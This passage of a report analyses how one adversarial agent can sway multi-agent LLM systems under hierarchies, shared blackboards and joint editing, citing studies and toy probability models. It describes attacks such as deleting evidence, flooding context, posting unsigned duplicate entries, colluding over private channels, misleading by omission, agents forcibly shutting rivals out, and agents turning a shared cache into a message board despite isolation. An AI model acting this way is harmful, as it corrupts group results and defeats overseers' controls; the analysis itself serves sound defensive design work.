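The same labels are used for different designs. One of Huang and colleagues' hierarchies had a judge and two debaters, one of them faulty, so the judge could compare the faulty debater's answer with a sound one. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to this kind of comparison. The supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy had only one worker and one path for its evidence, so if the message failed, the supervisor had nothing to compare it with.

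Zhou and colleagues' more detailed results support this explanation. When the message carrying the worker's evidence disappeared, the flat group's completion rate was about 66 percentage points higher than that of the other two, because the direct path still delivered the same evidence. When the fault hit an earlier message, before the two paths split, the difference was less than one percentage point. Changing the language model fixed at most 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat design fixed 19% to 27%.

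Both sets of figures need some caution. The conclusion of Huang and colleagues' paper gives higher losses for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors. Zhou and colleagues could count a task as failed if the required evidence was missing, even when the final answer was right, so their success rates understate how often the answers were correct.

### What the coordinator needs to see

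An extra path protects a group only from faults that don't affect both paths. In Zhou and colleagues' flat group, both paths carried one worker's evidence, so a dishonest worker could have deceived the final agent through both. To protect itself from a dishonest worker, a group needs a second worker that gathers its own evidence and a way for that evidence to reach whoever decides.

When agents talk to each other before reporting to a coordinator, their answers may no longer be independent. In Liu and colleagues' attack on office tasks, most of the agents did not recommend the unwanted payment in their first answers. A coordinator that had collected those answers would have seen this, but after the debate it saw only agreement.

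The coordinator must also compare the versions it gets, and its own reliability limits what the comparison can achieve. Suppose each version is corrupt with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and the coordinator always recognises a sound one. The coordinator itself is compromised with probability 0.05, in which case the group fails. With k versions:

probability of failure = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k

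This is 24% with one version, 8.8% with two and 5.8% with three. More versions can't bring it below 5%, the probability that the coordinator is compromised.

A compromised coordinator may be hard to notice because it can mislead the other agents just by leaving something out. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, agents tended to accept messages that had lost part of their content. Of the failed runs that had complete records and contained such messages, 76.2% showed no immediate sign that anything was wrong. Those omissions were accidental, but an adversarial coordinator could choose what to omit. The ability to mislead by omission adds to the advantage that a stubborn agent already has at the hub.

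### Do coordinators keep errors from multiplying?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software repair, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. People often cite it for the claim that coordinators contain errors, because it reports an error amplification factor for each structure. The table shows these factors and the share of tasks completed, from the current version of the paper, which covers 260 combinations of model, structure and task set.

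| Structure | Error amplification | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Coordinator with separate workers | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Coordinator, with some talk between workers | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Agents that all talk to one another | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Separate agents whose outputs a program joins together | 17.2 | 37.0% |

Kim and colleagues estimated amplification from the tokens in the agents' logs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. A factor of 17.2 therefore doesn't mean that 17 times as many answers were wrong, and the groups' rates of failed tasks were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. Groups with a coordinator had lower amplification than groups in which all agents talked to one another, but completed slightly fewer tasks.

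Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression, which estimates how each factor relates to performance when the others stay the same. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658), and its effect did not vary significantly with the number of tools a task required (p = 0.332). Higher amplification was associated with worse performance on tasks that a single agent already did well (p = 0.022), but this interaction was not among the three results that survived a correction for testing many factors at once. The regression could hardly have isolated the effect of amplification, because each structure had the same amplification value for all tasks and models.

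The weak result for separate agents still fits the explanation based on comparison. Their outputs all reached one place, but nothing compared them or put them to a vote, so errors passed straight into the answer. However, Kim and colleagues studied the ordinary mistakes of honest agents and planted no faulty one, so their figures describe how structures handle errors in general and don't measure how far one agent can move the outcome.

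### Who checks the coordinator?

In Huang and colleagues' main tests, the faulty agent did the work and never gave the final verdict, so the low losses they report for hierarchies were measured with a sound agent at the top. They also made the task-setting agent faulty in one flat and one linear system. These systems then solved 25.3% and 22.0% of programming problems, compared with 29.3% and 26.8% when the agent that wrote the code was faulty. The gaps are only about seven or eight of 164 problems each, but both suggest that the agent giving instructions has more influence.

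A coordinator's ability may matter less than its honesty. In web-browsing tests by Kim and colleagues, groups with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than groups with weak workers and a strong coordinator in all three model families. Lu and colleagues' results on planning suggest the same pattern. A designer could therefore make the coordinator a simpler model that is easier to inspect and use the strongest models as workers. However, neither study tested such a group against an adversarial agent.

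Huang and colleagues compared two further defences. In one, an added inspector read every message and corrected the errors it found. In the other, every agent was told to challenge what it received. The table shows the share of programming problems solved by a linear group of three agents. Without a faulty agent, the group solved 76.2%.

| Defence | Faulty instructions | Errors inserted into messages |
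|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Inspector | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| All agents may challenge | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Both | 75.0% | 73.8% |

The two defences worked about equally well on average, but the inspector concentrates influence. It can rewrite every message, so an adversary that controlled it would control everything the other agents read. Letting every agent challenge the others recovered most of the lost performance without giving any single agent that power.

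## What does a shared blackboard do to influence?

In a hierarchy, the coordinator controls what information the other agents receive. A blackboard removes that control because the agents read one another's findings directly. But something must still choose who acts next, keep the workspace in order and decide when the work is done. Each of these jobs can bring more influence than posting findings does.

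According to Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, the first blackboard system was Hearsay-II, developed between 1971 and 1976. It interpreted spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. With a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, it got 90% of test sentences right.

*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a version of the system with 13 programs, called knowledge sources. One divided the sound into segments, another posted possible syllables, a third posted words that fitted those syllables, and so on up to whole phrases. Each program ran only when a certain kind of entry appeared on the blackboard, never because another program called it, and it could then add a hypothesis or modify an existing one.

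The computer did not have time for every possible action, so a scheduler estimated how useful each waiting action would be and ran the one with the highest priority. A program whose actions never reached the top of the queue had no influence, however good its hypotheses would have been. One of the 13 programs rated the credibility of every new or changed hypothesis. Another selected the output and stopped the work when a complete sentence had a high enough rating or resources ran out. The design had to cope with mistakes but not sabotage, since all the programs came from one project.

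### One cycle with language models

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, built a blackboard system called LbMAS, in which language-model agents take the place of the knowledge sources. Each agent ran on either Llama-3.1-70B or Qwen-2.5-72B, two models from 2024. For each question, the system first creates several expert agents, which join a planner, a critic, a conflict-resolver, a cleaner and a decider. A cycle then works as follows:

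1. A control unit, also a language model, reads the question, the board and a description of each agent's abilities. It selects the agents that will act.
2. The selected agents take turns reading the whole board and adding a message, so later ones also see what earlier ones have just written.
3. If the control unit has selected the critic, it points out errors. The conflict-resolver names agents that contradict each other, and these can argue in a private space before posting again. The cleaner removes messages that it considers useless or redundant.
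4. If the decider finds enough on the board for a solution, it gives one and the work stops. Otherwise, a new cycle begins.

After four cycles without a decision, every agent gives an answer, and the answer most similar to the others wins. The table compares who holds each kind of power in the two systems.

| Power | Hearsay-II | LbMAS | What an adversarial holder could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting | Knowledge sources | Agents that the control unit selects | Add false findings |
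| Choosing who acts | Scheduler | Control unit | Keep an agent with the right answer from posting |
| Changing or removing entries | Knowledge sources can modify hypotheses | Cleaner can delete messages | Get rid of evidence for the right answer |
| Ending the work | A stopping program | Decider | Stop when the wrong answer is ahead, or simply give it |

Deletion is especially powerful in LbMAS because the agents have no memories of their own, which Han and Zhang left out to save tokens. When the cleaner deletes a message, even the agent that wrote it no longer has a copy, and the other agents may not notice that anything is missing.

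The decider's power made almost no difference to accuracy when all agents were honest. Across six sets of questions, groups averaged 81.68% when the decider could give the answer and 81.65% when all agents voted. Agreement among the agents doesn't fully explain this, since the two methods scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other on the MATH set of mathematics problems, where all agents agreed only 29.4% of the time. Han and Zhang did not test a dishonest decider.

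### Names, deletion and space

If entries don't carry their authors' names, one agent can pass for several. Suppose four honest agents each post one finding, with a 0.7 probability of being right, and an adversarial agent posts false entries. A reader adopts the answer with the most entries behind it, breaking ties by coin toss. With one false entry, the reader gets the right answer 65.2% of the time, the same as if the five agents had each cast one vote. This falls to 44.6% with two false entries, 24.0% with three, and zero with five, when the false entries outnumber the honest ones.

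Names solve this problem if the system adds them, because agents then can't sign as someone else and readers can count each author only once. But names may lead readers to judge an entry by its author's reputation instead of its evidence, which is one reason some human panels are anonymous.

A board can also record how confident each agent is in its entry. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives sample code in which the entry with the higher confidence wins a conflict. This favours agents that overstate their confidence. Confidence is 1 by default, so an honest agent that enters a lower figure could lose to one that left the default unchanged.

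Whether agents can erase entries matters as well. On an append-only board, agents can add entries but not change or remove them, so an adversarial agent can't delete the evidence against its answer. But false entries also stay, and they can mislead agents that join long after the author has stopped working. Honest agents can post a correction, but it helps only those that read it before they act. (Overwriting matters even more in joint editing, where the shared text is itself the outcome.)

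Designers can limit an entry's influence by limiting who reads it. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a main agent posted requests for data on a board. Helper agents, most of them responsible for a group of files, decided for themselves whether to respond. Their replies went to a second board that only the main agent could read, so the helpers couldn't influence one another. But the main agent alone decided which replies to use, so it had the influence of a judge. The system's success rate was 13% to 57% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best alternative tested, including one in which a coordinator assigned the work.

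Many shared memories have no such limits. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists clutter, competition between agents to write and a lack of access controls among the problems of simple shared memories.

An agent can attack the others by cluttering the board, because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If agents see only the latest 20 entries, an agent that posts 20 times in a row hides everything else. If the system tries to show them the whole board, it may stop working. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that overfilled the agents' context, and it caused an error in all 30 runs. The attack used only a fraction of the resources that the task did. Limiting the number and length of each agent's entries would reduce this risk.

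### One adversarial agent in Terrarium

Terrarium is a testbed in which language-model agents cooperate through append-only boards. In its three tasks, ten agents schedule meetings, six choose outfits whose colours should match or differ from one another's, and eight decide when to run household appliances so that total demand stays within the sustainable power supply. Each agent has private information and controls part of the result, such as the times of the meetings it owns. Agents first discuss their plans on boards shared with some or all of the others, then act.

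Nakamura and colleagues tested attacks on the meeting task with GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model. The joint score measures how well the final schedule suits the whole group, relative to the best and worst possible schedules.

| Condition | Joint score |
|---|---|
| No attack | 81.8 |
| One adversarial agent | 81.7 |
| An outsider corrupts messages once | 80.8 |
| An outsider corrupts messages twice | 80.6 |
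| An outsider corrupts messages three times | 79.1 |

The adversarial agent lowered the score by 0.1 points, while scores within each condition typically varied by 5 to 10 points. These figures don't support a statement in the paper that a single adversarial agent is enough to misalign the whole system, and Nakamura and colleagues themselves describe the reductions as not significant.

A possible reason is that the agents never had to settle on one answer. The adversarial agent could mislead the others about its preferences, but each still set its own meeting times. The same agent might do more harm if the group had to choose a single plan. The joint score could also understate its influence, because the total might hardly change if the agent got the meeting times it wanted and another agent got worse ones.

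A private channel beside the public board could help several agents work against the rest. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used Terrarium to give two agents such a channel without telling them to collude. Most of the 19 models they tested showed some tendency to use it for aims that conflicted with the group's. But agents that planned to collude often didn't act on their plans, so judging them by their messages alone would overstate their influence on the outcome.

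### When other agents look at the board

An entry has no influence if the other agents have already looked at the board and never look again. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of four agents solving short arithmetic problems. Two agents each had half of a calculation and needed the other's result. All four could save notes in a shared store, but their instructions didn't mention other agents, and the notes didn't show who had written them.

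Two researchers built the experiment separately and ran 50 groups in each condition. The table gives both sets of results for GPT-6 Astra.

| Condition | Agents that looked after their partner first wrote | Groups in which both partners got the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store, with an instruction to check it again | 99 and 97 of 100 | 49 and 47 of 50 |
| Shared store, without that instruction | 0 and 0 of 100 | 1 and 0 of 50 |
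| Private stores, with the instruction | Not possible | 0 and 0 of 50 |

All the partners looked at the shared store at the start, when it was still empty. The first notes usually appeared one step later, so agents had to look again to see them. In the first set of runs, 29 agents that weren't told to check again had a partner that wrote something. Of these, 16 had already submitted an answer when their partner wrote, and the other 13 were still working but never looked again.

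The instruction also affected whether agents saved notes. At least one partner saved a note in all 50 groups with the instruction, but in only 28 and 23 of the 50 groups without it. Some groups therefore failed because there was no partner's note to find. Claude Sonnet 5 agents rarely saved their results even with the instruction, and at most one group in 50 succeeded.

Timing matters less when an entry is on the board from the start. When Abrahamsson and colleagues put the needed results in the store beforehand, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 48 and 50 of 50 groups. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in all of its groups, although it had written nothing in 100 groups in the first version of the experiment. An adversarial agent that posts before the others begin could therefore reach every agent with a false claim, while a later correction reaches only those that look again. To keep agents from missing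 the correction, a protocol can require each one to reread the board just before its final answer.

The results in the store were all correct, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would accept a wrong one. In one group, two agents with separate problems happened to save their answers under the same name, and the second answer replaced the first. The first agent read the wrong number, recognised the mistake and submitted its own answer. It could do this because it had everything it needed to solve its problem, whereas the two partners had no way to check each other's results.

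Agents can also use shared storage as a blackboard when no one designed it for that. Abrahamsson and colleagues report that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test environments used a shared software cache as a message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

### Blackboards compared with discussion

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparison between a board and a discussion in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*. They tested four protocols on 2,450 difficult medical questions, running each question three times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

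In the open committee, five agents answered independently, read one another's signed answers and evidence, and then answered again. A judge then decided after seeing both rounds. In the anonymous evidence board, a program collected the evidence from five independent answers and removed the agents' names, the number of agents behind each answer, and the links between evidence and answers. A judge then decided from the board alone.

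| Protocol | Accuracy | Tokens used, relative to a single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 39.88% | 1.00 |
| Majority vote of five | 41.06% | 4.96 |
| Open committee | 42.20% | 10.73 |
| Anonymous evidence board | 41.89% | 6.07 |

The committee's lead over the majority vote was small but statistically significant, while the board's lead could have been due to chance. In the three protocols with several agents, at least one agent started with the right answer on many questions that the group got wrong. If the group had always picked the right answer when one of its agents had it, accuracy would have been 13 to 14 points higher.

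Ji and colleagues looked at questions on which the most common first answer was wrong but a less common one was right. A majority vote would always choose the popular wrong answer on these questions. The committee chose it in 73.25% of cases, and the evidence board chose it less often, in 59.61%.

Even so, the board was no more accurate than the committee overall. In some cases, its judge may have replaced the popular wrong answer with another wrong one. The judge also couldn't see how many agents supported each answer, which may have led it to reject some correct majority answers.

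Removing the links between evidence and answers may have hurt too. In a separate test, a judge ranked right candidates above wrong ones 65.5% of the time when it saw each candidate's own reasoning. This fell to 48.2%, about chance, when Ji and colleagues swapped the reasoning between candidates. The swap created false links, which are more misleading than missing ones. A board could keep the links and still hide the names.

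The comparison provides little evidence about how agents influence one another on a board, because the five agents never read the board. The committee and the board also differed in several ways at once, so the gap between them can't be attributed to anonymity alone.

Ji and colleagues also connected five agents in four ways: as a star, a hierarchy, a fully connected group and a ring, in which each agent saw only its two neighbours. Accuracy was similar in all four. Between 90% and 95% of runs ended after one round, so the connections had little chance to affect the results. When forced to continue for six rounds, the agents used 33 to 49 times as many tokens as a single agent, without consistent gains. All of these agents were honest, so the results don't contradict Abedini and colleagues' finding that an adversarial agent is most dangerous at the hub.

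Other comparisons of blackboards measure accuracy or reliability. Han and Zhang's system averaged 81.7% across their six sets of questions, while three systems in which agents debate or exchange their reasoning averaged 72.4% to 80.6%. Some of this difference may come from the critic and the other specialised agents rather than the board.

*Proxifield* (Tambwekar, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared a shared board with a star, in which agents communicate through a central coordinator, in simulated sea rescues by drones. In the harshest test, where most agents permanently stopped working during the mission, groups with a board kept 58.3% of the reward they earned without failures, while groups with a coordinator kept 38.8%. But when no agents failed, groups with a board did worse than those with a coordinator as team size grew. A board may help a group cope with missing agents, but an adversarial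 agent is a different problem because it stays and keeps posting.

None of these studies replaced an honest agent with an adversarial one in both a blackboard system and a debate while keeping the models, questions and token budget the same. It is therefore unknown which of the two gives a single agent more influence.

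## Who prevails when agents edit the same text or code?

A blackboard can hold contradictory entries until a rule or an agent chooses between them. Joint editing often has no such step, so the outcome is whatever the text or program contains when the work stops. An agent's influence therefore depends on whether its changes survive and on who can undo them. The amount of its text that survives is a poor measure of this influence, because changing one number can matter more than adding a page.

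### One paragraph under four rules

Suppose agents A and B open the same paragraph at the same time, and it gives a bridge's weight limit as 20 tonnes. A has read the latest inspection and changes the limit to 12. B is adversarial and changes it to 30, saving a moment after A.

Under a last-write-wins rule, the software keeps only the most recent version, so B's 30 replaces A's 12. B never saw A's change, and A may not notice that its change is gone.

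With a lock, an agent reserves the paragraph before changing it, and others have to wait. (Assigning each file to one agent in advance has a similar effect.) If A gets the lock first, B can't change the number, but if B gets it first, A can't correct the number until B releases the lock.

A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) lets agents edit their own copies of a document at the same time. The software treats each insertion and deletion as a separate operation, and all copies that have received the same operations end up identical. Suppose two agents change a bridge's weight limit of 20 tonnes at the same time. Both delete "20", A inserts "12" and B inserts "30". Both insertions survive, so the limit becomes 1230 or 3012 tonnes, depending on how the software orders simultaneous insertions. All copies now contain a number that neither agent proposed, so whoever corrects the sentence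 afterwards decides the limit.

With review before acceptance, neither change takes effect until a reviewer approves it. The reviewer can accept A's change and reject B's. If the reviewer rejects both, the old limit of 20 tonnes stands, although neither agent supports it.

| Rule | Who can override whom | What helps an adversarial agent most |
|---|---|---|
| Last write wins | Any agent can override all earlier ones | Saving last, or often |
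| Lock or assigned file | Nobody can override the holder | Claiming important files first, or assigning them |
| CRDT merge | Simultaneous insertions all survive, but any agent can delete them later | Making the final clean-up |
| Review | The reviewer can override every author | Becoming the reviewer |

Last write wins is particularly weak against an agent that keeps saving. Suppose four honest agents each save an answer once, without considering what is already there, and each is right with probability 0.7. An adversarial agent saves a wrong answer m times. If all the saves come in random order, then:

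probability that the wrong agent saves last = m ÷ (m + 4)

When each agent saves the shared file once, the group ends up right 56% of the time, compared with 65.2% under a majority vote. The 56% falls to 35% if the adversarial agent saves four times, and to 14% if it saves 16 times. Agents get only one ballot each in a vote, but they can save a shared file repeatedly unless the protocol prevents it.

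Review limits this influence but also blocks some correct changes. If an honest reviewer judges each change correctly 70% of the time, it approves 30% of the wrong changes. Requiring approval from two independent reviewers lowers this to 9%, but lowers the share of correct changes approved from 70% to 49%.

### Overwriting, merging and claiming files

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) compared several of these rules on programming tasks. In the main test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ten minutes to write a financial ledger program of at least 15 files. In the full AgentRoom system, two agents edited shared files, and a CRDT merged their edits. They could send messages and were supposed to claim each file before writing it. The system refused a claim if another agent already held the file, but it didn't stop agents from writing to files they hadn't claimed.

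The table shows the average quality of the finished programs on a scale from 0 to 1, as scored by a language model.

| Arrangement | Quality | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, design and programming in sequence | 0.333 | 6 |
| Two agents in separate copies, later version of each file wins | 0.456 | 12 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents with merged files only | 0.575 | 11 |
| Merged files and instructions to cooperate | 0.588 | 7 |
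| Full AgentRoom, with claims and messages | 0.669 | 14 |

Two agents did worse than one agent alone when later files replaced earlier ones. Both tended to write a main server file, and one version silently replaced the other. Cho and Lee also ran the finished programs through ten checks, such as creating an account. The programs with overwritten files all started but failed the other nine checks. On average, programs passed 3.7 checks with a single agent, 4.9 with file merging alone, and 5.1 with the full system.

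Cho and Lee conclude that explicit coordination contributes more to the success of concurrent work than merging does. The full system had higher quality scores than the version without claims and messages, but the difference could be due to chance. When the programs were run, merging alone did almost as well as the full system. The evidence that silent overwriting causes harm is much stronger.

Merging and claiming files can both leave contradictions. In one run of the ledger task in another programming language, two files contained slightly different versions of the same four lists of permitted values, even though no agent had overwritten anything.

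Agents are also more likely to want the same file as the group grows. If N agents each choose one of K files at random, Cho and Lee give the chance of at least one collision as:

1 − (1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

If each agent picks one of five files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is 20% for two agents, 52% for three and 81% for four. Copies of one model probably overlap more often, because they make similar choices. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their separate lines of work the same name.

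Letting agents claim files prevents conflicting edits but gives influence to agents that claim early. In one of Cho and Lee's logged runs, an agent claimed the file that defined the program's shared data types after 47 seconds, and another agent reported waiting for it. The agent that writes such a file makes decisions that the others have to build on, much as the first speaker in a debate can set its terms.

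A strict lock would also let an agent hold up the work by claiming a file and never writing it. In another run, an agent claimed a file but still had not created it, so a teammate wrote it. Across 65 runs, agents left an average of 11% of the changed files unclaimed. Runs with at least one unclaimed file had higher average quality (0.67) than runs with none (0.58). This is only a correlation, but agents did sometimes break the rules to fix a teammate's mistake or fill a gap.

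### Checking for changes before each write

A version check makes an agent look at other agents' changes before it can overwrite them. In the bridge example, the system would reject B's 30 because A had changed the paragraph since B opened it. B would then receive the text with A's 12 in it and could try again. An honest agent might leave the 12 alone, but an adversarial one can still change it to 30. The last write therefore still wins, although no agent can overwrite a change by accident.

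*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called STORM, in which a manager agent assigns different files to engineer agents that share one workspace. An agent's write goes through only if nobody else has changed any file since the agent read it, including files it isn't editing. If the write is rejected, the agent gets the current text, a list of what changed and a short reservation on the file it wanted to edit. The manager reviews the engineers' work and is the only agent that can make changes permanent.

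The main experiment used 16 software projects with much of their code removed. STORM and a rival system each had up to four engineer agents. In the rival system, each engineer worked in a separate copy and the manager merged the copies afterwards. The table shows the share of tests that the restored code passed, first averaged over projects and then pooled over all tests, which gives large projects more weight.

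| Model and measure | One agent | Separate copies | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, average over projects | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all tests | 20.7% | 24.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, average over projects | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, all tests | 34.0% | 16.7% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, average over projects | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, all tests | 26.8% | 18.5% | 32.3% |

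STORM beat separate copies in every comparison, but with two of the three models, a single agent had a higher average across projects. With Sonnet, the STORM runs also cost more, at about $292, compared with $212 for separate copies and $66 for a single agent.

Knowing what a teammate intended may have contributed more to STORM's lead than the version check did. Engineers had to put a signed comment above each block of code they changed, saying what it was for. Without these comments, STORM's scores with Sonnet fell to 70.9% on the average over projects and 26.6% on all tests. The second score was only 2 points higher than with separate copies.

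The comments also shift influence towards whoever writes first. Engineers had instructions to preserve another agent's comment and the code below it unless their own task required a change. An adversarial agent could protect harmful code with a reassuring comment. It could also repeatedly make small changes to a file that everyone reads, so that the system kept rejecting the others' writes as out of date. The reservation would not prevent this, because it covers only the file that the rejected agent wants to edit. Liu and colleagues tested neither attack, but they point out that agents can bypass the check by changing files from the command line.

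Two changes can both pass the check and still be incompatible. In nearly all of STORM's failed runs, agents had changed files outside their tasks, and the system had accepted changes to the same file from several tasks. Each write was based on the current text, but the resulting program didn't work.

AgentRoom and STORM measure task success and conflicts more than influence, and neither study changed one agent's goal to see how the finished program would differ. The saved records from Cho and Lee's runs don't show which agent made which change.

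### Keeping agents out of one another's files

Agents can also avoid contests over text by dividing it up. In Anthropic's game-building experiments, groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours and requested permission to merge their changes into a shared version. Groups of 80 agents made 876 requests when running on Sonnet 4.6 and 980 when running on Opus 4.6, but few succeeded. Many requests conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them.

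Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes merged, but mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with much work on shared files. Anthropic measured this overlap by how much of each agent's files other agents had written. This measure is closer to influence than a success rate is, but it misses cases where one agent's code forces others to change theirs.

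The proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem that Martin describes also relied on dividing the work. In the 11-day effort, each statement and its proof had a separate file that the computer could check independently, so agents could work in parallel without editing the same files. In the later run with 1,000 agents, the researchers supplied the 60 statements to prove and the definitions used in them, which left the agents less to disagree about. A team that has to agree on its own definitions can't avoid disagreements as easily.

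Dividing the work does not help when agents have incompatible instructions for the same object. Anthropic had three agents each convert the same program to a different programming language, without telling them about one another at first. The agents had enough control over the computer to shut one another out, so no editing rule could restrain them. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. When a run ended by force, the outcome depended on which agent could exclude the others, not on which language suited the program.

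### Drafting and reviewing

In the simplest form of joint editing, one agent writes a draft and another, the reviewer, produces the final version. The reviewer has full formal control over the result because it can ignore the draft. But the reviewers that Gong and colleagues tested didn't always ignore a wrong draft, even when they had the evidence to answer correctly without it.

The overall override rate was 11%, but it reached 32% in the worst combination of model and question set. Gong and colleagues also examined 82 cases in which a right answer had turned wrong. In 77 of them (94%), the reviewer had adopted the wrong answer in the draft. The drafting agent therefore influenced which answer the reviewer gave, rather than just distracting it.

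Several controls help rule out other explanations:

- **Source label:** Calling the draft "unverified tool output", or not naming a source, made no detectable difference. Deference to a teammate therefore doesn't seem to explain the effect, although some of these comparisons were too small to be conclusive.
- **Timing:** Reviewers that answered before they saw the draft still gave up right answers afterwards.
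- **Second attempt:** On database queries, DeepSeek-V3.2 turned nine right answers wrong after reading a draft and none when it tried again without one. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern.

The result on timing suggests that having agents answer independently before a discussion doesn't guarantee that they will defend their answers.

Gong and colleagues examined 60 reasoning records from the two stronger models they analysed and found that the reviewer typically cited the relevant evidence but still wrongly followed the draft. Telling reviewers to prioritise their evidence didn't reduce the problem, and step-by-step reasoning helped only some models.

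Removing drafts isn't a general solution because many of them are right. On questions with a wrong draft, removing it raised accuracy by 1.7 to 10.9 percentage points, depending on the question set. On questions with a right draft, removing it lowered accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 points. A program that removes suspicious drafts therefore has to be right often enough to make up for the useful ones it discards:

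break-even precision = loss from removing a right draft ÷ (loss from removing a right draft + gain from removing a wrong one)

Precision here means the share of removed drafts that were wrong. The break-even point was about 66% for database queries, where the drafting agent was wrong 61% of the time, and 94% for a set of questions where it was wrong 13% of the time. These figures are rough, because such large losses are hard to reconcile with the near-zero average effect of drafts in the main experiment.

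Even a wrong draft can contain something useful. When Kimi K2.6 wrote the drafts for one question set, its wrong drafts lowered reviewers' scores by 22.8 points on questions the reviewers could solve alone but raised them by 19.1 points on questions they couldn't. In most cases where a wrong draft helped, its reasoning contained the right answer. Pointing out the exact location of a mistake helped reviewers more than a general warning did. This suggests that a protocol should let a third agent mark specific errors in a draft instead of only accepting or rejecting it. However, Gong and colleagues supplied the error locations themselves, and a real checker would sometimes mark the wrong place.

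Some document editors built for people prevent AI agents from changing the text at all. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026) built one in which agents can only leave comments, partly because earlier research had found that writers feel territorial about their text and can take edits as criticism. In a week-long trial, 30 people in 14 teams fitted the agents into their existing habits of authorship and control and didn't treat them as team members. An agent in this editor can't override anyone, but it can still persuade a person to make a change.

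### What survives on Wikipedia

Wikipedia provides a large body of evidence on how people edit text together. An edit normally appears at once, but the site keeps every earlier version of the page, so an editor can revert the change by restoring one of them. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* found that editors reverted only about one in 31 edits on similar sites run by the company Wikia.

 *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021) treats this as a conservative measure of damage, because many reverts undo vandalism.

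A bad edit is easy to undo once someone notices it. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) found that when another editor reverted a newcomer's edit, the revert took a median of 105 minutes. This excludes newcomers' reverts of their own edits, which took a median of one minute and would make the community look much faster at rejecting edits than it is. The delay matters little for an encyclopedia article that lasts for years, but Cho and Lee's agents had ten minutes to write a whole program, so a bad change could easily have still been there when time ran out.

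Whether an edit survives can depend on who made it as well as on its content. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019) studied people who edited Wikipedia through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. It warns that other editors may have reverted good changes because Wikipedia's policy blocks Tor or because they distrusted Tor users. The number of reverts is therefore an imperfect measure of quality, and some editors may have less influence than their contributions deserve.

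In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied 17 language editions of Wikipedia that review some edits before publication. Edits by people without accounts or with little experience wait for approval, while readers see the latest approved version of the page. The system was very effective at hiding poor edits from readers. Its effects on the number and quality of contributions were moderate at most, though it may have discouraged some people without accounts. Editors with accounts become trusted automatically once they pass certain thresholds, so a patient adversary could make harmless edits until its changes no longer needed approval.

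Text that survives its first few revisions tends to last. *Individual focus and knowledge contribution* (2010) found a correlation above 0.97 between how many of each editor's new words survived five revisions and how many survived to the latest version of the article. Volume explains part of this correlation, since someone who adds many words will score high on both counts. Survival also doesn't prove approval, because later editors may never have checked the passage.

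Persistence doesn't seem to guarantee influence on Wikipedia. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Collaboration in Wikipedia* (2014) modelled editors as competitors for ownership of a page's content. The model predicts that only contributors who put in less effort than average keep a share of the page, and the data supported this. One explanation in the paper is that experts need less effort to write something good enough to survive. In the earlier example, by contrast, an adversarial agent won by saving its answer 16 times. Other Wikipedia editors can return to a page after the persistent one stops, but a team of agents with a deadline may run out of time to do so.

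## Which procedures limit dominance in human groups, and do they work for AI agents?

Researchers looked for ways to restrain dominant members of committees and expert panels long before groups of AI agents existed. A group can have members judge alone before they talk, bring out facts that only one member knows, choose a voting rule that gets quiet members to speak, or work without a central figure. None of the human experiments described here included a saboteur, so they are better evidence about undeserved influence among honest members than about sabotage.

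### Judging alone before talking

The nominal group technique, which Van de Ven and Delbecq developed in the early 1970s, puts a discussion between two rounds of private judgement:

1. Each member writes down an estimate without talking to the others.
2. The group meets and discusses the estimates freely.
3. Each member privately writes down a final estimate, and the organiser combines these into one result.

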